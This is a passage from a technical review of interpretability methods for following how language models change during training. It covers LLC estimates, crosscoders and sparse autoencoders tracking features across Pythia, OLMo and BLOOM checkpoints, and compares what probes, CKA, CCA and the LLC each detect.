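### How strong the evidence is

Most of these results come from very small models. The refined LLC, embryology and patterning studies also use Hoogland and colleagues' language model, so part of the agreement about when the induction circuit forms comes from studying the same design trained on the same data. Repeating training with four or five seeds shows that the early stages aren't specific to one run, but it can't show whether a larger model would have similar stages.

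The smooth LLC curves for larger Pythia models, described earlier, have no obvious plateaus that would divide them into stages. They also start at step 2,000, which may have been too late to capture the formation of induction heads. Barez and colleagues report that these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. For Pythia, that would be roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400.

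The Pythia-1B study by Ji and colleagues, described earlier, also includes the most demanding test on a larger model. They identified 26 heads and MLPs that help match brackets, using interventions but no information about the loss landscape. They then compared each component's local geometry during training with how much switching it off changed the model's predictions.

Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its importance (median rank correlation 0.51). But comparing each component's curvature with the typical importance of all 144 components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the agreement reflected a trend across the whole model. A count of steep directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. It followed changes in importance fairly well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside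 it (0.09). Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components becoming more important by having a stronger effect along directions that were already steep, which doesn't change the count. An LLC curve for a single head could therefore stay level while the head's role grew.

One of the study's results is more favourable to the usual estimator. During training, the R² of a linear probe for the distance to the last unclosed bracket rose from 0.034 to 0.684. Estimates from a standard sampler followed this rise moderately well (0.46), although none of the strictly local measures did. The sampler had moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed, so it isn't clear what property of the checkpoint its estimates reflect. The study also covers only one model and one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between an LLC estimate and importance at the final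 checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

A more general objection is that researchers have matched stages to changes only after training. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective" and say that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. A researcher who already knows the stage and has many measurements to choose from can probably find one that changed during it. Researchers could test for this by placing stage boundaries at random and counting how often the same measurements seem to match them.

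The objection applies less to the experiments that changed the training data. Wang and Murfet predicted which bracket rule each dataset would favour before they trained the new models. Hitchcock and colleagues studied a transformer that learned to generate grids in which a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. They used susceptibilities to predict that the model would learn this faster from grids with fewer filled squares, and retraining confirmed the prediction. However, both predictions were about the effect of changing the data, and both relied on measurements from already trained models.

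Predicting a transition during a training run is harder, partly because of how the stages are defined. A plateau is recognisable only once the curve has moved away from it, so researchers can see the start of a stage only after the change has begun. The slow rise in composition scores and susceptibilities from around step 2,000 looks more promising as an early warning. To test it, researchers would need to fix the measurement and its threshold in advance, apply them to a new run as it trained, and record the predicted step before the induction heads appeared.

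## How crosscoders follow individual features through training

The LLC can show when a network changed, but it shows little about what the network learned. A researcher can use a crosscoder to study when a model acquired a feature for plural nouns, or whether it later lost one for a particular word ending.

### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a layer's activations for one token, x, into a long list of feature activations, f, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds x from that list:

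f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + b′

Training adjusts E, D, b and b′ so that x̂ stays close to x while few features are active at once. Column i of D is the direction of feature i.

When SAEs are trained separately on two checkpoints, the same feature can have a different index in each, but a program can match the features up. SAEs trained with different seeds also learn partly different features, as He and colleagues point out. If an early feature has no match in the later SAE, the model may have lost it, or the later SAE may have split similar activations into different features.

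A crosscoder, a design that Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from all the checkpoints together. Every checkpoint processes the same token, and the crosscoder computes a single list of feature activations from all the results:

f = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜxₜ + b)

x̂ₜ = Dₜf + bₜ

Here t runs over the checkpoints. The feature activations are shared, but each checkpoint has its own decoder, Dₜ, so feature i has a separate direction dₜᵢ at each one. The loss is

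Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dₜᵢ‖

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The penalty includes the length of the direction because the crosscoder could otherwise avoid it by making the activations tiny and the directions long. If feature i doesn't help to rebuild the activations at checkpoint t, any length there only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks dₜᵢ towards zero.

### What a feature's decoder norms show

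Suppose a crosscoder trained on three checkpoints of the Lanyon model has a feature that is active on repeated surnames. The lengths of its three directions, called decoder norms, are:

| Checkpoint | Decoder norm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The relative decoder norm compares two checkpoints:

‖d₂ᵢ‖ / (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

This value is 0 for a feature found only at the earlier checkpoint, 1 for one found only at the later checkpoint, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong at both. In the example, it is 0.90 between checkpoints 1 and 2 and 0.53 between checkpoints 2 and 3, so nearly all the growth came in the first interval. The value would still be 0.53 if the feature's direction had turned by 90° in the second interval, so the cosine between the directions is worth computing as well.

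Unlike a probe's accuracy, the norm at checkpoint 1 measures how far that checkpoint's activations shift on the tokens where the feature counts as active. The third checkpoint can largely determine which tokens those are, because the checkpoints share the feature's activations. Like the backward regression that Kutluozen and colleagues used, the norm can miss properties that a probe could read but that account for little of the activations.

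In practice, a feature's decoder norm often agrees with how well a linear probe can detect the feature. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on each checkpoint of a small Pythia model to predict when each crosscoder feature was active. The probes' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm. This supports using norms to follow a feature's strength. However, many features changed at around the same point in training, and any two measures that respond to that change would be correlated.

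A crosscoder can give a feature a norm of zero at a checkpoint where the feature is present, because the sparsity penalty shrinks every direction. Suppose the feature's activation is 1 whenever it is active, and its real contribution at some checkpoint has length a. Ignoring overlap with other features, the crosscoder learns the length x that minimises (a − x)² + λx, which is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, the norms in the table would come from real lengths of 1.2, 2.8 and 3.0. If the first length had been 0.9, the crosscoder would have given it a norm of 0, and the feature would have seemed to first appear at checkpoint 2. Julian Minder and colleagues raised the problem of such sparsity artefacts in 2025, for crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat-tuned version.

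### Agreement features in three language models

Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to study how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. Each test compares two possible next tokens after the start of a sentence, such as "have" and "has" after "The octopi". They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM (a multilingual model) with about a billion parameters each.

To choose checkpoints, they plotted accuracy on these tests beside the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations, and looked for large changes in either.

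| Model | Chosen checkpoints (tokens seen) | Accuracy roughly level from |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 4 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 33 billion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 55 billion |

In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between the first and third of these checkpoints. For each model, the researchers trained one crosscoder on the last three checkpoints and others on neighbouring pairs. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and learned from the middle layer's activations on 400 million tokens. Training a three-checkpoint crosscoder took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

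Most of those features have nothing to do with agreement, so the researchers needed a way to find the ones that do. They defined a score for each test sentence:

m = log p(wrong token) − log p(correct token)

The indirect effect of a feature is the rise in m when the feature is switched off. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.04 and "has" 0.01, so m is −1.39. If switching off a feature for plural nouns makes the two words equally likely, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.39. Running this test for thousands of features would be slow, so the effects were estimated from gradients at ten points between the feature being off and fully active.

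The relative indirect effect is one checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE = |IE at this checkpoint| / Σ |IE at each checkpoint|

If the feature's indirect effects at three checkpoints are 0, 0.46 and 1.39, its RelIE values are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The formula uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts equally at another would look shared by the two.

To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues switched off the ten most important features for each type of sentence, one at a time. The ratio between the effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with RelIE, compared with 0.79 for the relative decoder norm in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. The high correlation with RelIE mainly shows that the gradient estimate is accurate, since RelIE estimates the same effects. The lower correlations with the decoder norm show that how strongly a feature is present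 is an imperfect guide to how much the task depends on it.

### Features that changed after accuracy levelled off

The table shows a few of Pythia's features, with the labels that the researchers gave them.

| Feature is active on | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
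| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied on features for particular words and endings, and later it relied more on features for whole grammatical classes. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 and 286 billion tokens, but the features the model relied on changed. Of the 24 features that ranked in the top ten at any of the three checkpoints, nine mattered mainly at the last one. Only one was classed as shared between the last two, and its RelIE was 0.69 at the final checkpoint against 0.30 at the one before. When the researchers widened the list to the top 100, however, they found that the most important features were mostly shared between those two checkpoints.

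The preposition feature is one of the more convincing cases. A separate crosscoder trained only on the last two checkpoints also found a feature for prepositions and similar words, with a RelIE of 1.00 at the final checkpoint. Such a feature could plausibly help because the model has to skip over "to the cabinet" to find the subject in "The keys to the cabinet".

OLMo changed in a similar way over a longer period. Its activations kept shifting between the checkpoints at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, while its accuracy stayed roughly level. Those two checkpoints shared several important features, including one for plural nouns that describe people by their jobs or attributes.

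In BLOOM, features for a single language were gradually replaced by features that several languages share. At 6 billion tokens, for example, the model had a feature that responded to main verbs only in English. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for each language and found that the lists overlapped most at the last checkpoint, although accuracy was about the same as at 55 billion tokens. Between those two checkpoints, the overlap dipped slightly for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

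The evidence for a trend towards abstract features depends on labels that people added afterwards. The annotators didn't see the RelIE values, which removes one source of bias, but they could describe only the features they understood. In the BLOOM crosscoder tested on English and French sentences, six of the top features were specific to the last checkpoint. One responded to punctuation and the other five had no label. The test sentences also influence which features appear. BLOOM had an important feature for "boss", probably because that noun is common in the test set.

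The fit was also uneven. When the researchers replaced Pythia's activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 at the successive checkpoints. The small rise at the earliest checkpoint isn't evidence of a better fit, because replacing activations can do less damage to a model that already predicts badly. At the last checkpoint, the crosscoder clearly missed something that the model uses, and some of it may concern agreement. Dead features, which never activate, were a smaller problem. This crosscoder had 19, and no crosscoder in the study had more than 425 among its 16,384 features.

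### Thirty-two checkpoints at once

Comparing three checkpoints can show that a feature appeared between 1 and 4 billion tokens into training, but not whether it appeared suddenly. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features on 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. They used activations from the middle layers of the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter models on 800 million tokens of text.

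They also changed the activation rule so that a feature contributes at a checkpoint only if its activation multiplied by its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold. A feature can therefore be on at one checkpoint and off at another for the same token. Their sparsity penalty levels off for large contributions, so it shrinks strong features less. It still rises steeply near zero, so weak features could still disappear.

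Some features were present in the random starting weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others started to form around step 1,000 and reached their peaks at many different times, some gradually and some abruptly. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, since only 21 of the checkpoints come from that step or later.

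A feature's direction also turned by nearly 90 degrees at step 1,000, then changed much more slowly afterwards.

Ge and colleagues used simple rules to identify particular kinds of feature in the larger model and find when they arose. A feature counted as an induction feature if it was active on the second A in a sequence A B … A B, but not on the first, in at least 20 cases. Features that depend on the previous token arose at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits how induction circuits work, since they rely on information about the previous token. But the induction features arose surprisingly late, given that induction heads in other models formed after about as much text as Pythia processes in 1,200 to 2,400 steps. The heads may form early and only later support features specific enough to meet the rule.

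A flaw in the crosscoder could also make such features seem to form late. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that were active on long passages with repeated text and helped with induction. Each existed during a different part of training, with no overlap. A researcher who looked at just one of them would conclude that the model suddenly learned to handle repetition and later forgot it. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature of this type was active at each checkpoint, but the total number grew with the size of the dictionary. The crosscoder had apparently split one lasting concept into several short-lived features.

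Ge and colleagues describe this splitting as rare and found it mainly among features that are active very often. They suggest it happens because the concept's pattern of activation changes slightly over time. Before treating a feature's disappearance as forgetting, it is sensible to look for another feature with a similar direction that appears at the same time.

Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, using the ten passages that activated each one most. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so peak time accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ratings. The result also depends on a language model's judgement of those ten passages, which may not represent everything a feature responds to.

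The features did have measurable effects on behaviour. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a similar number largely preserved it. On a harder task, in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object, removing the top features reduced performance as expected, but keeping only those features wasn't enough to preserve it. In the simpler task, features for plural nouns developed before features that mark phrases like "near the desk".

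### Two phases around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. Early in training, Pythia's predictions came to match how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow the current one. The loss fell close to the lowest value a model could reach using only those statistics, and most features formed after that.

They also estimated how much of the activation space the features occupied. Each feature's share is

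‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ rescaled to length 1. The share is 1 if no other feature overlaps with feature i, and 1/2 if one other feature has exactly the same direction and length. The total first fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that the features present at the start were compressed to make room for new ones.

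The turning point also appeared in two Pythia models with other seeds, in a GPT-2 model, with a different text collection, and with only 16 checkpoints. GPT-2's early features needed more careful interpretation because their norms peaked some way into training. Position information dominated the activations at the start, so rescaling them to the same average size at each checkpoint made everything else look weaker.

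The first phase may still contain useful features. A probe that He and colleagues trained on the last layer of Pythia-6.9B could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512. The two studies looked at different layers, and Ge and colleagues had no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. Even so, a probe trained on labels can pick out a weak direction that a crosscoder may omit because including it would barely reduce the loss. The loss also favours features that help reconstruct the later checkpoints over those that help only with the early ones, because 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later.

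### A crosscoder for the readout

He and colleagues applied the same idea to weights in October 2026. A model's readout matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the score for a token is the dot product of its row with the last activations. They trained a crosscoder to reconstruct every row at 32 checkpoints, using tokens as examples where the usual method uses pieces of text. This covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that might rarely appear in a sample of text.

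A single score combined six measures of change in the features, such as how much their norms grew and how far their directions turned. In all three Pythia models, it peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The peak fell in this window for 20 of the 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia, and in the adjacent window for the other. OLMo-2-7B's readout changed most at a similar fraction of training, but its peak didn't stand out clearly from shuffled data (p = 0.12).

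Probes applied directly to the rows gave an independent check. At step 0, they could not detect whether a word belonged to a category such as "animal", but by step 1,000 in Pythia-160M they could do so for all 35 categories tested.

Pythia's window also includes the end of warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. Warmup could be a cause of the change, so He and colleagues trained small models of 31 million parameters with different settings. Halving the warmup didn't change when the readout's features typically peaked. Quadrupling the readout's learning rate moved the typical peak from step 64 to step 32, and quartering it moved the peak to step 128. This is good evidence that the readout's own learning rate affects the timing, but each model was trained only once, and nobody has run the same experiment on middle-layer features.

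The life cycles of individual features were much less reliable than the overall date. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. The share of features that seem temporary therefore depends partly on which checkpoints the researchers include. The shares also varied with the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

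### Passing one dictionary on to the next checkpoint

Training a crosscoder on many checkpoints takes a lot of compute, because each checkpoint adds its own encoder and decoder. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAE-Track, which trains a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each checkpoint, starting each later one from the finished SAE of the checkpoint before it. For a Pythia model, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 to 15 million.

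Many features for single tokens exist before training, while features for concepts form gradually. Some features kept their meaning, some shifted to a new one, and others began as noise and came to represent something recognisable. One feature was at first active on "firm" in any sense, but by the end of training it responded only to "firm" meaning a company.

To measure how a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens, in context, that activated it most at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they calculated

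M = average similarity among those tokens − average similarity among random tokens

using the model's own activations. For concepts, M usually started low, rose smoothly and levelled off. The measure doesn't require the SAE to have tracked the feature correctly, which is a real advantage. But because the tokens come from the final checkpoint, it can't detect a concept that the model learned and later dropped, and it favours curves that end high.

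Many directions kept turning after the features' meanings had settled, consistent with the slow rotation in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders. This continued turning is a reason not to identify a feature by its direction alone.

Starting each SAE from the previous one preserves a feature's index number but not necessarily its meaning, so feature 212 can gradually come to represent something else. Xu and colleagues accept that the earliest features can't be tracked strictly. To test whether their method had created the overall pattern, they worked backwards from the final checkpoint and found similar curves. In one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed in the same direction early in training, which made M collapse and disrupted the tracking around that point.

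### Matching features after separate training

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained independent SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, on four layers of each model. To match features, they recorded each feature's activations on the same 20,000 tokens and computed the correlation r between every feature at one checkpoint and every feature at the next. A standard algorithm then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They accepted a pair only if r was at least 0.5, and counted unmatched features as born or dead.

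Very few features last by this standard. Only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one stayed matched at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 2,408 active features at the end of training. By contrast, Ge and colleagues found that most features persist once they form.

Much of the difference probably comes from the methods. Crosscoder training encourages reusing a feature across checkpoints, while independent SAEs can describe similar activations with different features. Stecher and colleagues also trained each SAE on no more than about 256,000 tokens, compared with 800 million for the crosscoders. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint with different seeds and counting the features that fail to match would provide a useful baseline. A rate of feature "deaths" below that baseline could be noise. Repeating the study with other seeds changed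 the number of persistent features by at most 12%, but they may not have been the same features.

Stecher and colleagues argue that the persistent features, which they call carriers, form a scaffold for the rest of the network. Of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M, 37 were present by step 1,000. Using activations at that step, a simple classifier could partly predict which features would become carriers. Given a random future carrier and a random other feature, it ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time. But only four of the 37 features it ranked highest were carriers.

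They then removed groups of features from all four layers at once and measured the rise in loss.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similar features that did not persist | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the larger model, carriers clearly mattered more than similar features that hadn't persisted. In the smaller one, the uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90).

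Nearly all of the carriers' effect on the loss came from those without clear meanings. A language model had labelled 32 of the 51 carriers with high or medium confidence, and removing these raised the loss by only 0.001. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text, raised it by 0.91.

Stecher and colleagues also report that the tokens a carrier responds to are largely settled by step 1,000, while its direction takes most of training to settle. The result about tokens follows partly from how carriers are selected, because a feature qualifies only if its activations stay correlated between checkpoints. The result about directions doesn't have that problem, and replacing the carriers' final directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing them.

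### When the dictionary stops fitting

Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in the last layer of Pythia-160M dropped from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept falling smoothly. Stecher and colleagues traced the drop to a change in the shape of the activations. The largest single value they recorded in that layer fell from 108 to 15, and the effective number of dimensions fell from 84 to 28. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's performance more than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE for ten times as long raised the number of active features at the final checkpoint only from 37 to 38. The activations had changed, but the SAE fitted them so badly that its feature count is a poor measure of how many concepts the layer still represented.

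Very large values, often called massive activations, can cause problems in the middle layers too. In one middle layer at step 40,000, the largest value was 655, while the whole activation vector for an average token had a length of only 56. Because the loss squares its errors, reconstructing that one token can count as much as reconstructing about 140 ordinary ones. A crosscoder might therefore use some features to follow a few unusual tokens. The largest value in that layer rose and later fell during training, and the norms of those features would change with it even if no concept had appeared or disappeared. Rescaling each checkpoint to the same average size doesn't remove this problem. Researchers can check for it by leaving out the most extreme tokens and retraining the crosscoder.

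### Features that move between layers

A feature that moves to another layer during training can look lost if only its original layer is tracked. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, therefore tracked features across both layers and time. They trained a small 12-layer image classifier for 300 epochs and fitted SAEs at many combinations of layer and epoch. To look for a feature at another layer or epoch, they applied its original SAE to the activations there and also searched an independently trained SAE for the feature that ranked images most similarly. They kept the higher of the two scores.

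Their examples include a feature that is detectable mainly in deep layers at first and in shallower layers later, another that stays in place, and a third that spreads across layers. CKA gives one number for each pair of representations, so it can't distinguish these cases. Järve and colleagues make the general point that two representations can be similar overall and still contain different features.

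Features moved towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones, mostly in the first part of training. At most about 4% of the features from any starting point moved towards deeper layers. In the regions with the most movement, the average shift was about 2.5 layers towards the input.

They also found that features in deeper layers became stable sooner than those in shallow layers. "Stable" here means that a feature stays within about one layer of its usual place, whereas the SVCCA and CKA studies measured how closely a whole layer resembled its final form. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that networks settle from the bottom up, because a deep layer could keep the same features in place while their directions continued to change.

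The method uses a low threshold for counting a feature as present. Järve and colleagues set each feature's threshold at half of its second-highest similarity score, so a feature whose best match elsewhere was 0.2 would count as present wherever the score exceeded 0.1. Some apparent moves could therefore be switches between related features. They also didn't repeat the training with other seeds, so their results don't show whether features of the same kind move at about the same time in each run.

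## What each method detects and how to combine them

A change in a network can affect some of these measurements and leave others unchanged. For a few simple kinds of change, we can work out from the definitions which measurements will be affected, so seeing one change while another stays the same can help show what happened in the network.

### A layer recodes its activations and the next layer undoes it

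Suppose a layer outputs h at one checkpoint and Ah at the next, where A is an invertible matrix. If the following layer's weights change from W to WA⁻¹, that layer computes WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, so every later activation stays the same.

A retrained probe with no penalty on its weights can undo the transformation, so it does equally well at both checkpoints. Invertible changes of this kind also leave CCA and the exact LLC unchanged. A crosscoder can keep its list of features and replace each direction dᵢ with Adᵢ.

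CKA and a frozen probe's accuracy can each change without the other. For example, a layer of the Lanyon model might have one neuron for names and one for repeated tokens, each outputting 1 or −1. If the two neurons swap places, CKA stays at 1, but a frozen probe for names now reads the repetition neuron, and its accuracy on the four example tokens drops to 50%. If the repetition neuron instead becomes three times as strong, CKA falls to 0.78, but the frozen probe still gets every name right. Stretching the representation slightly hardly affects CKA, and strengthening the repetition neuron by 10% lowers it only to 0.996. *POUR* (2025), which presents a method for making networks forget, proves that for small stretches the change in CKA is at most proportional to the stretch.

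Changes that resemble the swap occur in practice. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) followed networks as they learned a series of tasks. Individual activation vectors drifted between checkpoints, but much of the drift roughly preserved the relations between inputs, as measured by CKA. *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks seemed to have forgotten a task, but retrained probes did better than the networks' own outputs. The network's old readout is in effect a frozen probe, so it can fail even when a retrained probe can still read the information.

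The estimated LLC can change even when the exact one doesn't. Suppose the loss is (vw − 1)², where w is a neuron's incoming weight and v its outgoing weight. Setting both to 1 gives the same network as setting w to 0.1 and v to 10, and the exact LLC is 1/2 either way. But the sampler disturbs all weights by similar amounts, and the same disturbance of w raises the loss a hundred times as much when v is 10. With the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia, the estimate would be 0.14 for the first pair of weights and 0.48 for the second.

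Ji and colleagues encountered this problem in Pythia-1B. For brackets in natural text, they found a correlation of 0.16 between LLC estimates and components' importance when they scaled the disturbances to the typical size of each group of weights. The correlation was 0.56 when they used disturbances of the same absolute size for every weight. The second version also changed the overall size of the disturbances, so the choice of units may not explain the whole difference.

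Exact recodings of this kind are rarer in real networks than you would expect from the algebra, because a nonlinearity or normalisation step between two layers limits which changes the next layer can undo. Inside an attention head, though, the two matrices that determine what the head copies multiply each other directly, so any invertible A gives an exact recoding.

### Weights become redundant while activations stay fixed

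If every layer produces the same activations at two checkpoints, probes, CCA, CKA and crosscoders receive identical data and can't detect a change, apart from any randomness in their own training. The LLC can detect one because it also depends on how the loss would change if the weights were slightly different.

In a simple example, a neuron has two incoming weights, w₁ and w₂, and one outgoing weight, v. Its inputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The correct output is always 0, so the squared error is v²(w₁² + w₂²). At both checkpoints w₁ and w₂ are 0, so the neuron outputs 0. Between the checkpoints, v falls from 1 to 0, as it might under weight decay.

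When v is 1, any change to w₁ or w₂ raises the loss, and the LLC is 1. When v is 0, the incoming weights can vary widely as long as v stays close to 0, and the LLC is 1/2. With the Pythia settings, the estimates would be about 0.17 and 0.0007, respectively. They would correctly show that the LLC is lower when v is 0, but not by how much.

It is hard to find a real training run in which the LLC changes but the activations don't. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, the LLC fell as many of the normalisation weights went to zero, but the model also became worse on unusually large inputs, so its activations must have changed too.

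### A weak property appears

Suppose the layer starts with only the name neuron and then gains a weak neuron for repeated tokens, as in the earlier CKA example. Without noise, the R² of an unpenalised probe for repetition jumps from 0 to 1, while CKA with the earlier checkpoint barely falls and CCA stays at 1. A crosscoder may leave repetition out if its contribution to the activations is too small to justify the sparsity penalty.

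The exact LLC has no such threshold. Later layers can amplify a weak signal, so even a weak new property can change the LLC if it changes how tightly the loss constrains the weights. The LLC could also stay the same if the property made no difference to the loss.

It is less clear whether the estimated LLC does this in practice. Ji and colleagues compared LLC estimates for Pythia-1B's components with a probe for the distance to the last unclosed bracket. Over all 154 checkpoints, the estimate for a typical component had a correlation of 0.75 with the probe's score, but for changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was 0.05. The estimates followed the slow trend well but were nearly useless for finding when a particular step happened. The comparison also isn't a direct test of weak properties, because it didn't depend on how much of the activations' variance the distance accounted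 for.

### A structure appears that nobody thought to label

A probe can't track a structure for which nobody has labels, and the accuracy of a probe for a related property might rise at the same time and seem to explain the change. CKA and the LLC don't need labels. CKA responds if the structure takes up enough variance, and the LLC responds if the structure changes the geometry of the loss, but neither can identify what the structure is.

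A crosscoder can identify candidate features and passages that activate them, but people may not be able to interpret those features. This was the case for the unlabelled features in Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder for BLOOM.

The table collects these results. D marks entries that follow from the definitions, and E marks entries that rest on experiments.

| Method | Recoding that the next layer undoes | Redundant weights, fixed activations | Weak property | Unlabelled structure |
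|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained probe, no penalty | No change (D) | No change (D) | Rises (D) | No labels, so no curve (D) |
| Frozen probe | Can fall (D) | No change (D) | Rises only if trained at a later checkpoint (D) | No labels, so no curve (D) |
| CCA | No change (D) | No change (D) | Little or no change (D) | Falls if it replaces old directions (D) |
| SVCCA | No change if it keeps the same directions (D) | No change (D) | Usually no change (D) | Depends on variance (D) |
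| CKA | Can fall (D) | No change (D) | Barely falls (D, and E in BERT) | Depends on variance (D) |
| Exact LLC | No change (D) | Can move (D) | Can move, however weak the property (D) | Can move (D) |
| Estimated LLC | Can move (D) | Can move (D) | Followed a slow trend but not single steps (E) | Has marked some changes (E) |
| Crosscoder | Same features, new directions (D) | No change (D) | Can miss it (D) | Can propose a feature (E) |

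### Three studies that pair methods

Studies that use two of these methods often report the results side by side without testing whether one method's results predict the other's. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), for example, uses both probes and CKA on models of atoms and leaves that test to future work. Three other studies from 2026 show what combining methods can add.

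Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data contained only arbitrary city codes and the answers to questions such as how far apart two cities are, but a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from the activations. In a model trained on angles, the probe's R² began to rise shortly before the model's answers improved. The representations were essentially fixed after about 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising.

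One explanation is that the map of cities was finished early and the later layers were still learning to calculate angles from it. Another is that the representations gained a weak new property that Park missed. Park judged them to be fixed from plots of their highest-variance directions, which would not show such a property. A CKA map for each layer would help to test the first explanation, and probes for intermediate steps of the angle calculation would help to test the second.

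Park also fine-tuned a model that had learned all seven tasks on data about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, then used a probe trained only on real cities to locate the invented ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included questions about distance. Models trained only on distance also had particularly low CKA with models trained on the other tasks, so CKA gave some warning of the problem. The evidence is a correlation across seven tasks, and Park doesn't claim that raising CKA would fix the problem.

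*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* examines how much of a model's ability to work out who did what to whom comes from pretraining. It tests models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and reports F1 scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and correct answers. At the largest size, a simple readout scored 44.7% on a frozen pretrained model and 26.1% on an untrained one, while full fine-tuning reached 65.8%. During fine-tuning, CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers changed little.

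These results suggest that pretraining made much of the information readable and that fine-tuning reorganised the deeper layers. They don't show that the reorganisation involved semantic roles, because a recoding that didn't change what is readable would also lower CKA. Retraining probes at every epoch of fine-tuning would distinguish these possibilities. The score on the frozen model also overstates what a pure probe could read, since the token embeddings were trained along with the readout.

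*PRISM* reports the sharpest contrast between a similarity score and behaviour. The table shows how often three models solved held-out mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. It also shows each model's lowest CKA across layers, comparing the two checkpoints on mathematics prompts.

| Model | Solved before | Solved after | Lowest CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 75.5% | 79.5% | 0.9997 |
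| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 43.1% | 64.6% | 0.9996 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 61.6% | 83.0% | 0.9993 |

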